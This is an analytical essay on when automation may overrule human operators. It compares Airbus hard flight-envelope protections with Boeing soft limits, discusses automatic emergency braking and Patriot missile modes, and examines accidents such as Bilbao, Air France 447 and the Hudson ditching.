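# Whether Automation May Overrule a Human: Aircraft Flight Limits, Emergency Braking and Automatic Weapons

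## What it means for a machine to overrule a person

Many machines can now override their operators, meaning that they block, change or replace what the operator does. A flight computer does this when it holds back a pilot's command. People can also override machines, as a pilot does by disconnecting an autopilot. Final authority is the power to settle what happens when the two conflict. Automatic help for operators dates back at least to 1913, when Orville Wright won a trophy for flying hands-off with an automatic stabiliser (Billings, 1991, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*). Controls that keep a pilot inside the flight envelope, the range of speed, angle, bank and load within which an aircraft flies safely, were still new when Billings wrote. Some cars and weapons have comparable powers.

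In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and its captain ditched it on the Hudson River in New York. Everyone aboard survived. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled his sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The A320 is fly-by-wire, which means that computers read the pilot's inputs and move the control surfaces. At that low speed, the computers weakened his command to keep the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) below the value at which the wing stalls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2010 that the angle at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees and the permitted maximum was 17.5, so the captain got less nose-up movement than the limit allowed. The NTSB also found that the protection let him pull fully back with no risk of a stall.

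In a more ordinary case, a driver looks away just as the car ahead slows hard. The driver's car detects that the gap is closing and that the brake pedal is untouched, so it brakes automatically.

The third case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the radar of a US Army Patriot air-defence unit showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Commanders had been keeping launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator halts it. Nobody halted it, and it fired. The Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed the aircraft. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes the case in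 *Patriot Wars* (2017).

### From a warning to an act nobody can stop

Interventions range from weak to strong, roughly as follows.

| Step | What the machine does | What the person can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Gives an alert | Anything, including nothing | A cockpit alarm for approaching ground |
| Resist | Makes the action harder | Push through with extra effort | A steering wheel that stiffens during a risky lane change |
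| Block | Cancels or limits the action | Anything except that action | The A320's limit on angle of attack |
| Act unless stopped | Carries out an action by itself | Halt it in time | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Act with no way to stop it | Carries out an action by itself | Deal with the result | Some engine controllers of about 1990, which cut an overspeeding engine to idle and had no lock-out |

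Even an alarm, the weakest step, can help a lot. Billings reports that crashes of sound aircraft into terrain fell sharply after ground-proximity alarms were introduced in airliners in 1975. But an alarm works only if the person responds, and a distracted or overloaded person may not.

The table is ordered by how much the machine does. Ordering it by how little control the person keeps would give a different result, because a pilot cannot override an absolute block, whereas an operator can, at least formally, stop a weapon that fires by itself. A single scale from less to more automation hides this difference.

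### Who starts, who can stop, who prevails

Who starts an action, who can stop it, and who prevails when person and machine disagree are separate questions. In the Hudson River landing, the captain started the action and the computers limited it. He could not override the limit while the system worked normally, so the machine prevailed. In automatic emergency braking, the machine starts the action, and the design determines whether the driver can cancel it. When the Patriot missile system is in automatic mode, the machine starts the engagement, but the operator can halt it or abort the missile in flight, so in principle the operator prevails.

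Designers can also leave it unclear whether the person or the machine prevails, which is probably the worst arrangement. In 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew then engaged the autopilot while that mode was still active. They pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed the tail to climb. *Driving automation*, by Young, Stanton and Harris, describes a crew fighting its own aircraft. The nose rose to about 40 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

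Automation can limit an operator through hard or soft protection. Hard protection is a limit in the controls that the operator cannot exceed while the system works normally. The standard example is the A320's guard against stalling. Soft protection warns or resists, but the operator can override it with deliberate effort. The pilot of a Boeing 777, for example, can exceed a limit by applying more force than usual to the control yoke. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research centre, compares aircraft design philosophies and concludes that each carries its own risks.

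When a machine can carry out an action itself, human consent means that it may act only after a person approves. In semi-automatic mode, for example, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. Under human veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time, as Patriot does in automatic mode. People in the field often call these arrangements "in the loop" and "on the loop". Under a machine veto, the machine may block a person's action but may not start that action itself. A car has a machine veto if it can prevent a lane change into the path of a faster vehicle but never changes lanes on its own.

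The word "autonomous" is much less useful. Hawley reserves it for systems in which people cannot intervene, which excludes Patriot even in automatic mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts Patriot among the weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. People can therefore agree on every fact about who starts and stops a Patriot engagement but disagree about whether the weapon is autonomous.

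### Blocking an action and starting one

A driver can fail by leaving out a necessary action or by taking a wrong one. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, base their analysis on this difference. A machine that brakes when the driver has not braked for a slowing car starts an action nobody ordered, while a machine that intervenes when the driver begins to steer into an occupied lane blocks an action the driver ordered.

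A car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake. But to block a lane change in time, it has to infer the driver's intention from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and that inference is much less reliable.

False interventions, in which the machine acts when it should not, also differ in their consequences. If a car brakes hard on a clear road, the car behind may hit it. If it wrongly blocks a lane change, the driver loses the chance to make a proper one or, under soft protection, pushes a little harder. Blocking is often the more modest option, but it is harmless only when staying on the present course is safe. Young and colleagues give the example of a speed limiter that the driver cannot override. A driver halfway through overtaking meets an oncoming car, and the safest way out may be to accelerate briefly past the speed limit, which the limiter prevents.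 They acknowledge an estimate that such limiters could prevent up to 37% of injury accidents, but object that it leaves out the accidents the limiters might cause. In their view, hard protection suits only functions where the context does not matter, such as anti-lock brakes.

People seem to object more to a machine that blocks them than to one that helps them. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments, run by Inagaki with Makoto Itoh and colleagues, in which drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them when they had failed to. They did not fully accept one that made a dangerous lane change impossible, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated computer made no errors, so false interventions during the experiment cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed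 to do but will resist one that prohibits what they want to do. That is plausible, though it rests on one manoeuvre of each kind, and the lane-change block was also one that drivers could not override.

Some systems both block a person's action and start one of their own. If an Airbus pilot panics after a collision warning and pulls back hard on the stick, the aircraft limits the pull and also applies full thrust without being asked. The difference between blocking and starting an action is greater with weapons than with aircraft or cars, because a machine that wrongly blocks a shot may leave a crew undefended, while one that wrongly fires can kill someone whom no person chose to attack.

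### A right to override, and the means to use it

A formal right to override a machine is of little use to someone who lacks the time to use it, the information to judge when to use it, or a working control.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at long, uneventful monitoring, and when something goes wrong they are slow to notice it and slower still to take over. An operator who needs the whole minute to work out what is happening has no time to use the veto that the rules provide.

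A person can lack the information they need even when the equipment works as designed. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but alerts about approaching ground take priority over it. On the Hudson flight, 15 ground alerts sounded in the last 300 feet and no low-speed warning did. The NTSB also found that Airbus's training did not cover how the protection could weaken a pilot's stick inputs, so the captain had not been taught how the system sharing control with him would behave at that moment.

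Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The crew can let it run or stop it, but has few chances in between to influence the engagement.

Where these conditions are missing, formal authority can serve mainly to assign blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. Inagaki and Sheridan argue more generally that if a person had almost no time to decide, it is unwise to hold them responsible merely because they had full formal authority. Hawley adds that officials are often satisfied that a weapon is under human control when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in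 effect fully automatic.

ARI traces the problem back to design and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. That is about right, though new procedures can still improve oversight somewhat. After 2003 the Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's identifications. But procedures cannot give crews more time while a missile is in flight, and Hawley still saw similar errors in later tests.

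### Billings's principle and the case against it

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made the classic case that the person should prevail. He called his approach human-centred automation, meaning automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of air traffic control, adopted this definition. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, draws on his guidelines.

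Billings argues that the human operator must be in command because the pilot in command bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and US regulations give the pilot essentially unlimited authority to meet it. In his account, a commander must be involved in the operation, which requires information about it, including information about the automation. The automation must be predictable, because otherwise the pilot cannot tell a fault from normal behaviour. The pilot and the machine must also monitor each other, since people make mistakes too, and each needs some indication of what the other is trying to do.

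This view rests on the claim that aircraft, weather and computers all go wrong in ways no designer foresaw, and that people can reason under uncertainty and improvise where a program cannot. Billings therefore advised designers not to take away a pilot's power to exceed normal limits without "truly compelling reasons", and he preferred soft limits to hard ones. He cited incidents in which one crew avoided a collision with an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank, and several others pulled harder than the legal load limits allowed and nearly all recovered their aircraft, with damage. These cases show that pilots sometimes need to exceed the limits, but not how often doing so loses an aircraft that a hard limit would have saved.

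Billings suggested that requiring a pilot's approval might keep the pilot involved, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to stop approval from becoming perfunctory. His worry is close to what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Inagaki and Sheridan challenge the principle that the human should always have final authority, using the cases where it is hardest to defend. A person may fail to notice a danger, misread it, or not foresee what comes next, and even someone who understands the situation perfectly may have no time to act. They ask whether a machine that has detected the danger should do nothing because no one has ordered it to act. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If that means the human must always be in control, automatic emergency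 braking is not allowed. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, supporting this with a probability model of braking and lane changes.

Billings himself wrote that automation must perform tasks so time-critical that people may be unable to do them effectively. The remaining dispute is about cases where a person is present and able to act but appears to be making a mistake, and the machine may also be misreading the situation. Air defence combines this problem with time pressure. Hawley says he is less optimistic about such systems than he used to be, but he accepts a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack because operators who tried to control each engagement closely could be overwhelmed.

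## Airbus: limits the pilot cannot exceed

The Airbus A320 entered airline service in 1988 with hard protection in pitch and roll, and Airbus has used the same approach on its later fly-by-wire airliners. The protections are mostly a machine veto. A pilot can demand any manoeuvre, but the computers deliver only as much of it as stays within the flight envelope.

### From sidestick to elevator

When the pilot of an A320 pulls the sidestick back, it sends an electrical signal to the flight control computers. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by the Spanish investigation agency CIAIAC, describes five of these computers. One controls pitch at any given moment, and another takes over if it fails.

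The computer adds the two pilots' stick inputs. The sticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, but each has a button that disables the other's stick. The computer then treats the total as a demand for load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g. Level flight is 1 g, and pulling back demands more. The computer calculates the elevator movement needed to produce that load factor, applies the limits, and signals hydraulic actuators to move the elevator. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft roughly holds its new path and trims itself.

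Strictly, the computer controls a mixture of load factor and pitch rate called C\*. *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* (Niedermeier and Lambregts) gives the original definition as C\* = Δn + (V/g)q, where Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate, g is gravitational acceleration and V is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. Airbus uses a variant in which the weight on pitch rate changes with airspeed.

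A conventional airliner that slows down tends to lower its nose and regain speed. Under Airbus's C\* control method, an aircraft instead holds its path and can keep losing speed until the pilot or the automatic throttle adds thrust. This did not meet the US certification rule on speed stability, so Airbus needed protections at the edges of the flight envelope to show equivalent safety. The limits therefore serve partly to offset this side effect of the control method and partly to guard against pilot error.

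### Normal law and its limits

A control law is the set of rules that turns stick movements into control-surface movements. Normal law applies while the system is working properly. Its main limits on the A320 are as follows.

| Quantity | Limit | What the computers do |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps in, +2 g to 0 g with flaps out | Give no more, however far the stick moves |
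| Bank | 67° | Stop the roll, and return to 33° if the pilot lets go |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up (25° with full flaps), 15° nose-down | Stop the nose there |
| Angle of attack | 17.5° at flap setting 3, 15° with full flaps | Hold the angle at or below the maximum, even with the stick fully back |
| Speed | 350 knots, or Mach 0.82 at high altitude | Raise the nose above this speed, overriding a forward stick |

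The angle-of-attack limit works by changing what the stick controls. With full flaps, the protection switches on at 12 degrees. The stick then commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor, ranging from about 12 degrees with the stick at neutral to 15 degrees with it fully back.

At 13 degrees, a separate function called alpha floor sets the engines to full take-off thrust without any action by the pilot. It does not work below 100 feet during landing, which matters in two of the accidents described below.

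### How the protections fall away

According to Airbus, normal law stays active after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, describes the stages on the larger A330. In alternate law, the stick still commands load factor in pitch and the load-factor limit remains, but the angle-of-attack protection is lost, leaving only a stall warning. In direct law, the stick positions the control surfaces directly, with no protections.

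Unreliable airspeed data can cause a reversion to alternate law. The A330 has three airspeed sources, and its computers normally use the middle value. If one source differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. They also change if the agreed airspeed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This is reasonable because a limit calculated from false data can be dangerous, but it depends on the computers detecting the fault. Limits have been dangerous when the computers failed to spot a bad sensor.

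An Airbus pilot has no ordinary control for selecting direct law, whereas a Boeing 777 pilot can take direct control with a single guarded switch (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). An Airbus crew can force a reversion by switching off computers or air-data units, but that procedure is meant for faults and is of little use to a pilot who has only seconds to act.

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that pilots would need training to use an override button and that there was no data to base that training on. The degraded laws are also harder to fly safely. BEA points out that an A330 in alternate law, with no protections left and too little thrust to hold its speed, will eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick. A frightened pilot who pressed the button would lose stall protection when they were most likely to need it.

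### Airbus's case for hard limits

The argument for hard limits is strongest when a pilot suddenly sees terrain ahead. The best escape is to climb as steeply as the wing allows, which means flying close to the stall. In a conventional aircraft the pilot has to judge by feel how hard to pull, and may climb less steeply than the aircraft could or stall it.

To avoid hitting terrain in an Airbus, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and holds it there. The aircraft pitches up to the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Lauber said "you don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane." Evans reports that pilots lose less height this way than by controlling the aircraft manually. He gives no trial data, but the mechanism makes the claim believable. He also reports that in most collisions with terrain, the difference between survival and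 death is about 100 feet.

Airbus demonstrated such limits before the A320 flew. At the 1986 Farnborough air show, a modified A300 flew at 300 feet and 95 knots with its nose 30 degrees up, then banked into a climbing turn. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, its technical editor asked why this A300 could perform a manoeuvre that no other airliner could safely attempt.

The protection also guards against more ordinary mistakes. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed while approaching Paris in 2012. The crew did not notice until the protection activated. The flight ended without damage.

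### Habsheim: protection without height or thrust

On 26 June 1988, three months after the A320 entered service, an Air France A320 with 136 people aboard made a low, slow pass at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France. It flew into the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died. The French inquiry blamed the crash on flying lower than the surrounding obstacles, at a very low and falling speed, with the engines at idle, and on applying power late.

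Investigators found no fault in the equipment. According to FlightGlobal, they found that the crew only partly understood how the aircraft would help them, and especially where that help would stop. The angle-of-attack limit can keep a slow aircraft from stalling, but it cannot make the aircraft climb without thrust. The crew were also below 100 feet, where alpha floor does not work.

A French pilots' union alleged a conspiracy to destroy data that would have proved the system fundamentally flawed. FlightGlobal concluded that history has shown the union to be wrong. But Airbus's early publicity is unlikely to have helped pilots see where the protection ended. One explanation of the A320 read, "It can't fly too slow; it can't fly too fast." Fernando Alonso, later head of Airbus's flight test division, admitted that the company could have explained the system much more effectively.

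### Bilbao: a pull-up the computers resisted

The limits worked at Habsheim, where the crew had expected too much of them, but they caused the accident at Bilbao. On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people aboard was landing there in gusts coming off the mountains. In the last 200 feet it met an updraft, a downdraft and another updraft, while a growing tailwind reduced its airspeed. Both pilots pulled back, but the nose did not rise.

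The captain selected full power too late to abandon the landing. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down, descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, with a peak load of 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed and the airframe was beyond economic repair. One passenger suffered a serious injury, probably in the evacuation.

CIAIAC traced the cause to a prediction in the software. The angle-of-attack protection did not wait for the measured angle to reach its threshold. It used this formula:

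predicted angle = measured angle + f × rate of change of the angle

The factor f was 0 when the nose-up stick input was below 5 degrees and rose steadily to 1 at 10 degrees. Airbus had added the rate-of-change term so that the protection would come on earlier in a violent pull-up. At Bilbao the two pilots' inputs added up to more than 10 degrees, so the rate of change counted in full just as a gust was raising the angle of attack quickly. The predicted angle passed 12 degrees and the protection switched on, although the measured angle never exceeded 10 degrees and the permitted maximum was 15.

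Two further features made things worse. While the protection is active, the computers lower the nose when the aircraft slows. This damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. CIAIAC thinks the computers may have treated the loss of airspeed from the tailwind as the start of a phugoid and pitched the nose down just before impact. The second feature was that a pilot had to push the stick forward to switch the protection off, which no pilot would do while sinking towards a runway.

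Airbus fed the recorded stick movements and the reconstructed winds into a simulation, and the simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had. Earlier software, without the prediction term, did not reproduce the accident. So this was a false intervention by a system working as designed. Other things contributed. CIAIAC says the protection would probably not have come on if only one pilot had pulled, and an earlier decision to abandon the landing might have saved the aircraft. Still, a limit that the crew could override would probably have let them raise the nose, with at least 5 degrees left before the maximum angle.

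In March 2001 the French authorities ordered interim precautions for gusty conditions: crews were to land with less flap and at least 10 knots of extra speed, and to abandon the landing at once if a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. Airbus then changed the A320's software, removing the prediction term and making the protection easier to switch off below 200 feet. The new software had to be installed across the fleet before December 2002.

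FlightGlobal reported after the accident that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection. CIAIAC also lists a 1999 landing at St John in Canada where the protection activated incorrectly and prevented a gentle touchdown. The designers could correct the fault in every aircraft at once, which nobody can do with a pilot's bad habit, but they did so only after the fault had wrecked an aircraft.

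A related restriction contributed to a fatal accident in Warsaw in 1993, when a Lufthansa A320 landed fast on a wet runway with a tailwind. The A320's logic blocked reverse thrust and the wing panels that destroy lift until it detected a definite touchdown, to prevent their use in flight. Because the wheels were aquaplaning and not spinning, the logic delayed the reverse thrust and panels after the pilot had selected them. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. FlightGlobal says the investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened without the delay.

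### Air France 447: the protection had gone

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew, as the Flight Safety Foundation records. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers rejected the readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) lists "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" as the next event in its summary of the official findings.

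The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. According to the BEA, an A330 with working angle-of-attack protection cannot stall, however long the crew hold the stick back. In alternate law, the same movement took the aircraft far past the stall, to an angle of attack of 40 degrees. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that the automatic trim made recovery even harder, because it followed the copilot's inputs until the tailplane reached its nose-up stop.

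The stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* the pilots never referred to it. BEA gives several reasons why a crew might miss or disbelieve it:

- The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises that concentrated on how the protections work in normal law. At cruising height the margin between the normal angle of attack and the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees.
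- The display said that protections were lost, without making clear which ones, and no message said that the airspeed readings were the cause.
- In a conventional aircraft a pilot has to pull harder and harder to approach a stall. In alternate law the A330 gives no such cue.

The stall warning also became misleading. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

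This crash happened after the stall protection had switched off, so it was not a case of a machine overruling its pilots. It supports Airbus's view that stall protection is worth having, but it counts against the wider design, because the protection disappeared when the pilots were most confused and they had little practice at flying without it. BEA suggests, as one of several hypotheses, that the copilot made strong nose-up inputs because he had difficulty handling two kinds of control at once, since in this form of alternate law roll control becomes direct while pitch control does not. BEA also found that other crews had tended to dismiss similar stall warnings as false, which makes it hard to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots.

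### The last seconds over the Hudson

The US Airways aircraft that ditched in the Hudson five months earlier kept its protections because its captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, soon after the bird strike. The crew never reached the checklist item for starting it. The NTSB found that the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law without the unit running.

The captain meant to hold a safe gliding speed, but under heavy workload he let it fall, and in the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest selectable speed. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. When he pulled the stick fully back, the nose rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees and then returned to 9.5, although the angle of attack was still below the maximum. In a performance study quoted on the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, NTSB engineers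 attributed this to the phugoid damping. CIAIAC suspected the same kind of damping at Bilbao, and neither of the software changes made afterwards removed it. One pilot on the thread reasonably asks why the damping should act so close to the surface, where an aircraft will touch down before any slow oscillation can develop.

The effect of the lost pitch is uncertain. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft was descending at 13 feet per second when it hit the water, against the 3.5 assumed in certification, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage. But the NTSB attributed the hard touchdown mainly to low airspeed. In simulator trials, pilots who knew what was coming met Airbus's target conditions for ditching only once in 12 attempts. The NTSB also says the aircraft gave the maximum performance for its weight and configuration, which is hard to reconcile with about 3.5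 degrees of unused angle unless it means the maximum the control laws would permit. The NTSB asked for better training on the protection but did not ask Airbus to change it.

On balance, the protection probably helped. The captain was flying slowly, overloaded and without a working low-speed warning, and a stall at 100 feet would have been much worse than a hard ditching.

### Should a pilot be able to pull more than 2.5 g?

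Pilots' best-known objection concerns the load factor limit. Airliner structures have a 50% safety margin, so an aircraft designed for 2.5 g should survive about 3.8 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who ran aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that margin. Too much g may damage the aircraft, he wrote, but "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact." He proposed a switch on the sidestick that would allow 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

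His side could cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew reached 5 g in the dive and recovery. The aircraft lost large parts of its tail, but they landed it safely in San Francisco.

Lauber answered that an Airbus would not have got into that dive. The 747's autopilot held altitude while the speed fell, until it ran out of control authority. On an Airbus, he said, the low-speed protection would have given up altitude to keep speed. He also argued that few pilots experience close to 2.5 g in training, and that the extra half g could turn the beginnings of a stall into a full one. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance. Rogers pressed this point, noting that Airbus's software includes a special control law for abnormal attitudes, which would be unnecessary if the aircraft could never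 leave its flight envelope.

Rogers's switch could make a difference only when the aircraft is flying faster than about 1.6 times its stalling speed in level flight. The most g a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly the square of the ratio of the aircraft's speed to that stalling speed, so at lower speeds the wing would stall before reaching 2.5 g. The FAA puts the A320's lowest selectable speed at about 1.23 times stalling speed, where the wing can produce only about 1.5 g.

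At higher speeds, extra g could save a good deal of height. In an idealised pull-out from a dive at constant speed, the height lost is inversely proportional to the load factor minus one, so pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g would reduce the loss by 40%. Rogers is therefore right that the limit can increase the height lost in a fast, late escape. The calculation doesn't show whether startled pilots would use the extra g well, and Lauber had no data on that either.

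Pilots' opinions on hard limits tend to follow the aircraft they fly, so they do not settle whether aircraft should have such limits. *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) cites a 1995 survey of Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas pilots in which only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits. It also cites a later study in which some pilots wanted a switch giving them full authority.

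In the accidents at Habsheim, at Bilbao and on the Hudson, the limit that mattered was the one on angle of attack, not the load factor limit that Rogers criticized. All three aircraft were at or below approach speed, too slow to reach 2.5 g, so an override for load factor would not have raised the nose in any of them.

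## Boeing: limits the pilot can push through, and what the safety record shows

The Boeing 777, first delivered in 1995, gives its pilots the kind of override Rogers wanted on the A320. It was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, so its computers could have enforced hard limits, but Boeing chose soft ones for almost everything. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, writes in the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777* that none of the 777's envelope protections limits what the pilot can do.

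### Force instead of a stop

The 777 keeps the traditional control column and wheel, and a mechanical link joins the captain's set to the first officer's, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Motors move these controls while the autopilot is flying. When a pilot rolls the aircraft past 35 degrees of bank, a motor pushes the wheel back towards level. The pilot can hold the steeper bank, but must keep pushing harder than the motor.

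The protection against flying too slowly depends on how the aircraft controls pitch. Boeing adds a speed term to C\*, the quantity that Airbus uses. Niedermeier and Lambregts write the result as C\*U = C\* − K × (airspeed − reference speed), where K sets the strength of the speed correction. The pilot chooses the reference speed with the trim switches. If the aircraft slows below it, the computers lower the nose, so a pilot who wants to fly slower has to keep pulling back or choose a new reference speed. The pilot cannot set the reference speed below a certain minimum, so at speeds under that minimum the pilot cannot trim away the pull force, which rises more steeply close to the stall.

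| Quantity | What the 777 does | What the pilot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Adds force and a spoken warning beyond 35° | Hold a steeper bank by overpowering the motor |
| Low speed | Blocks trimming below a minimum speed, and adds force near the stall | Keep pulling, even into a stall |
| High speed | Blocks trimming above the maximum operating speed, and adds force beyond it | Keep pushing |
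| Load factor | Sets no fixed ceiling | Pull more than 2.5 g |
| Engine thrust | Caps it at the rating the airline chose | Nothing more, even in an emergency |

Bartley does not give the forces in pounds, though their size determines how soft the limits are. If the force is too light, a startled pilot will push through the limit, and if it is too heavy, a weaker pilot may in effect face a hard limit.

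The thrust cap is an exception to Boeing's approach. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes a Pratt & Whitney engine for the 777 that can be rated from about 74,500 to 84,600 pounds of thrust. Lighter versions of the aircraft get a lower rating, which their crews cannot exceed. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, a pilot can push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust.

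The later Boeing 787 controls pitch the same way as the 777, but its computers hold the bank angle much as an Airbus's do. A 787 pilot writing in Air Facts says its protections are similar to the 777's but not the same, and that it also cannot be trimmed into a stall.

Brennan and Li report that Boeing says it leaves authority with the pilot because the crew is responsible for the safety of the flight and automation is there to aid them. Billings makes a similar argument. Bartley adds that the aircraft should behave as pilots would expect from their training and experience. The pilot can tell from the extra force that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, but still decides whether to proceed.

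Rogers adds that when designers have missed a contingency, a hard limit replaces pilot error with design error. But soft limits rely on effort to separate pilots with good reason to exceed a limit from pilots making a mistake, and a frightened pilot who has misread the situation can pull just as hard as one who has read it correctly.

Soft protection can also disappear, as hard protection did on Air France 447. If a 777 loses all its air data, it drops into a secondary mode with no envelope protection. The 777's backup modes also switch off the automatic trim, which would probably have helped the Air France crew, because the tailplane would not have moved to its nose-up limit as the copilot kept pulling back.

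In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew let it get too slow. The 777's automatic throttle can normally add thrust at low speed even when switched off. According to Brennan and Li, the pilot had inadvertently put it into a rare mode without this protection, and neither Boeing's manuals nor the airline's fully explained the system. The NTSB asked for Boeing's training manual to explain and demonstrate when the protection is missing. Like the crew at Habsheim, the Asiana crew had relied on a protection without knowing its limits.

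### China Airlines 006

Pilots who want full authority cite China Airlines Flight 006, the Boeing 747SP whose crew pulled 5 g over the Pacific. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a less favorable account of the crew.

On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was at 41,000 feet, flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people aboard, when its outer right engine lost power. The captain told the flight engineer to restart it there, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. The autopilot held the altitude and the speed fell. The autopilot also had to counter the uneven thrust using only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, because it did not control the rudder. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the correction needed eventually exceeded what the autopilot could apply, and the aircraft began to roll right.

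The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and missed the growing bank. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster but did not correct the roll properly, and the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. The instruments showing its attitude had swung so far that the first officer thought they had failed. The captain pulled back as the speed passed the maximum operating limit. The aircraft then slowed to between 80 and 100 knots, well below its stalling speed of about 155. He lowered the nose, the speed passed the limit again, and both pilots pulled back. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and the captain saw the horizon and levelled off at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

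The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Young and colleagues argue that hard protection would have prevented the pilot from recovering, because he needed control inputs outside the envelope. This is probably too strong. The aircraft was flying at about 180 knots when the captain began to regain control. A wing that stalls at 155 knots in level flight can produce only about 1.35 g at 180, so a 2.5 g limit would have made no difference at that point. Reaching 5 g takes nearly 350 knots, so the heaviest pull came earlier, in cloud, when the captain did not know the aircraft's attitude. That pull may still have saved the aircraft by ending a dive sooner. With a 2.5 g limit, the pull-out would have taken more height, and the published sequence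 does not show whether the aircraft had enough.

Lauber's reply, that an Airbus's low-speed protection would have prevented the dive, fits the NTSB's account fairly well but doesn't address the roll, which came from uneven thrust. Airbus's bank limit would have addressed the roll, but so would the 777's system that automatically applies rudder when the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10% of the rated thrust. The 747SP had neither design's protections, and either would probably have interrupted the sequence before the pilots needed to pull 5 g. The aircraft's survival is good evidence that an airliner can withstand more than its design load, but it does little to show that pilots need the authority to exceed that load.

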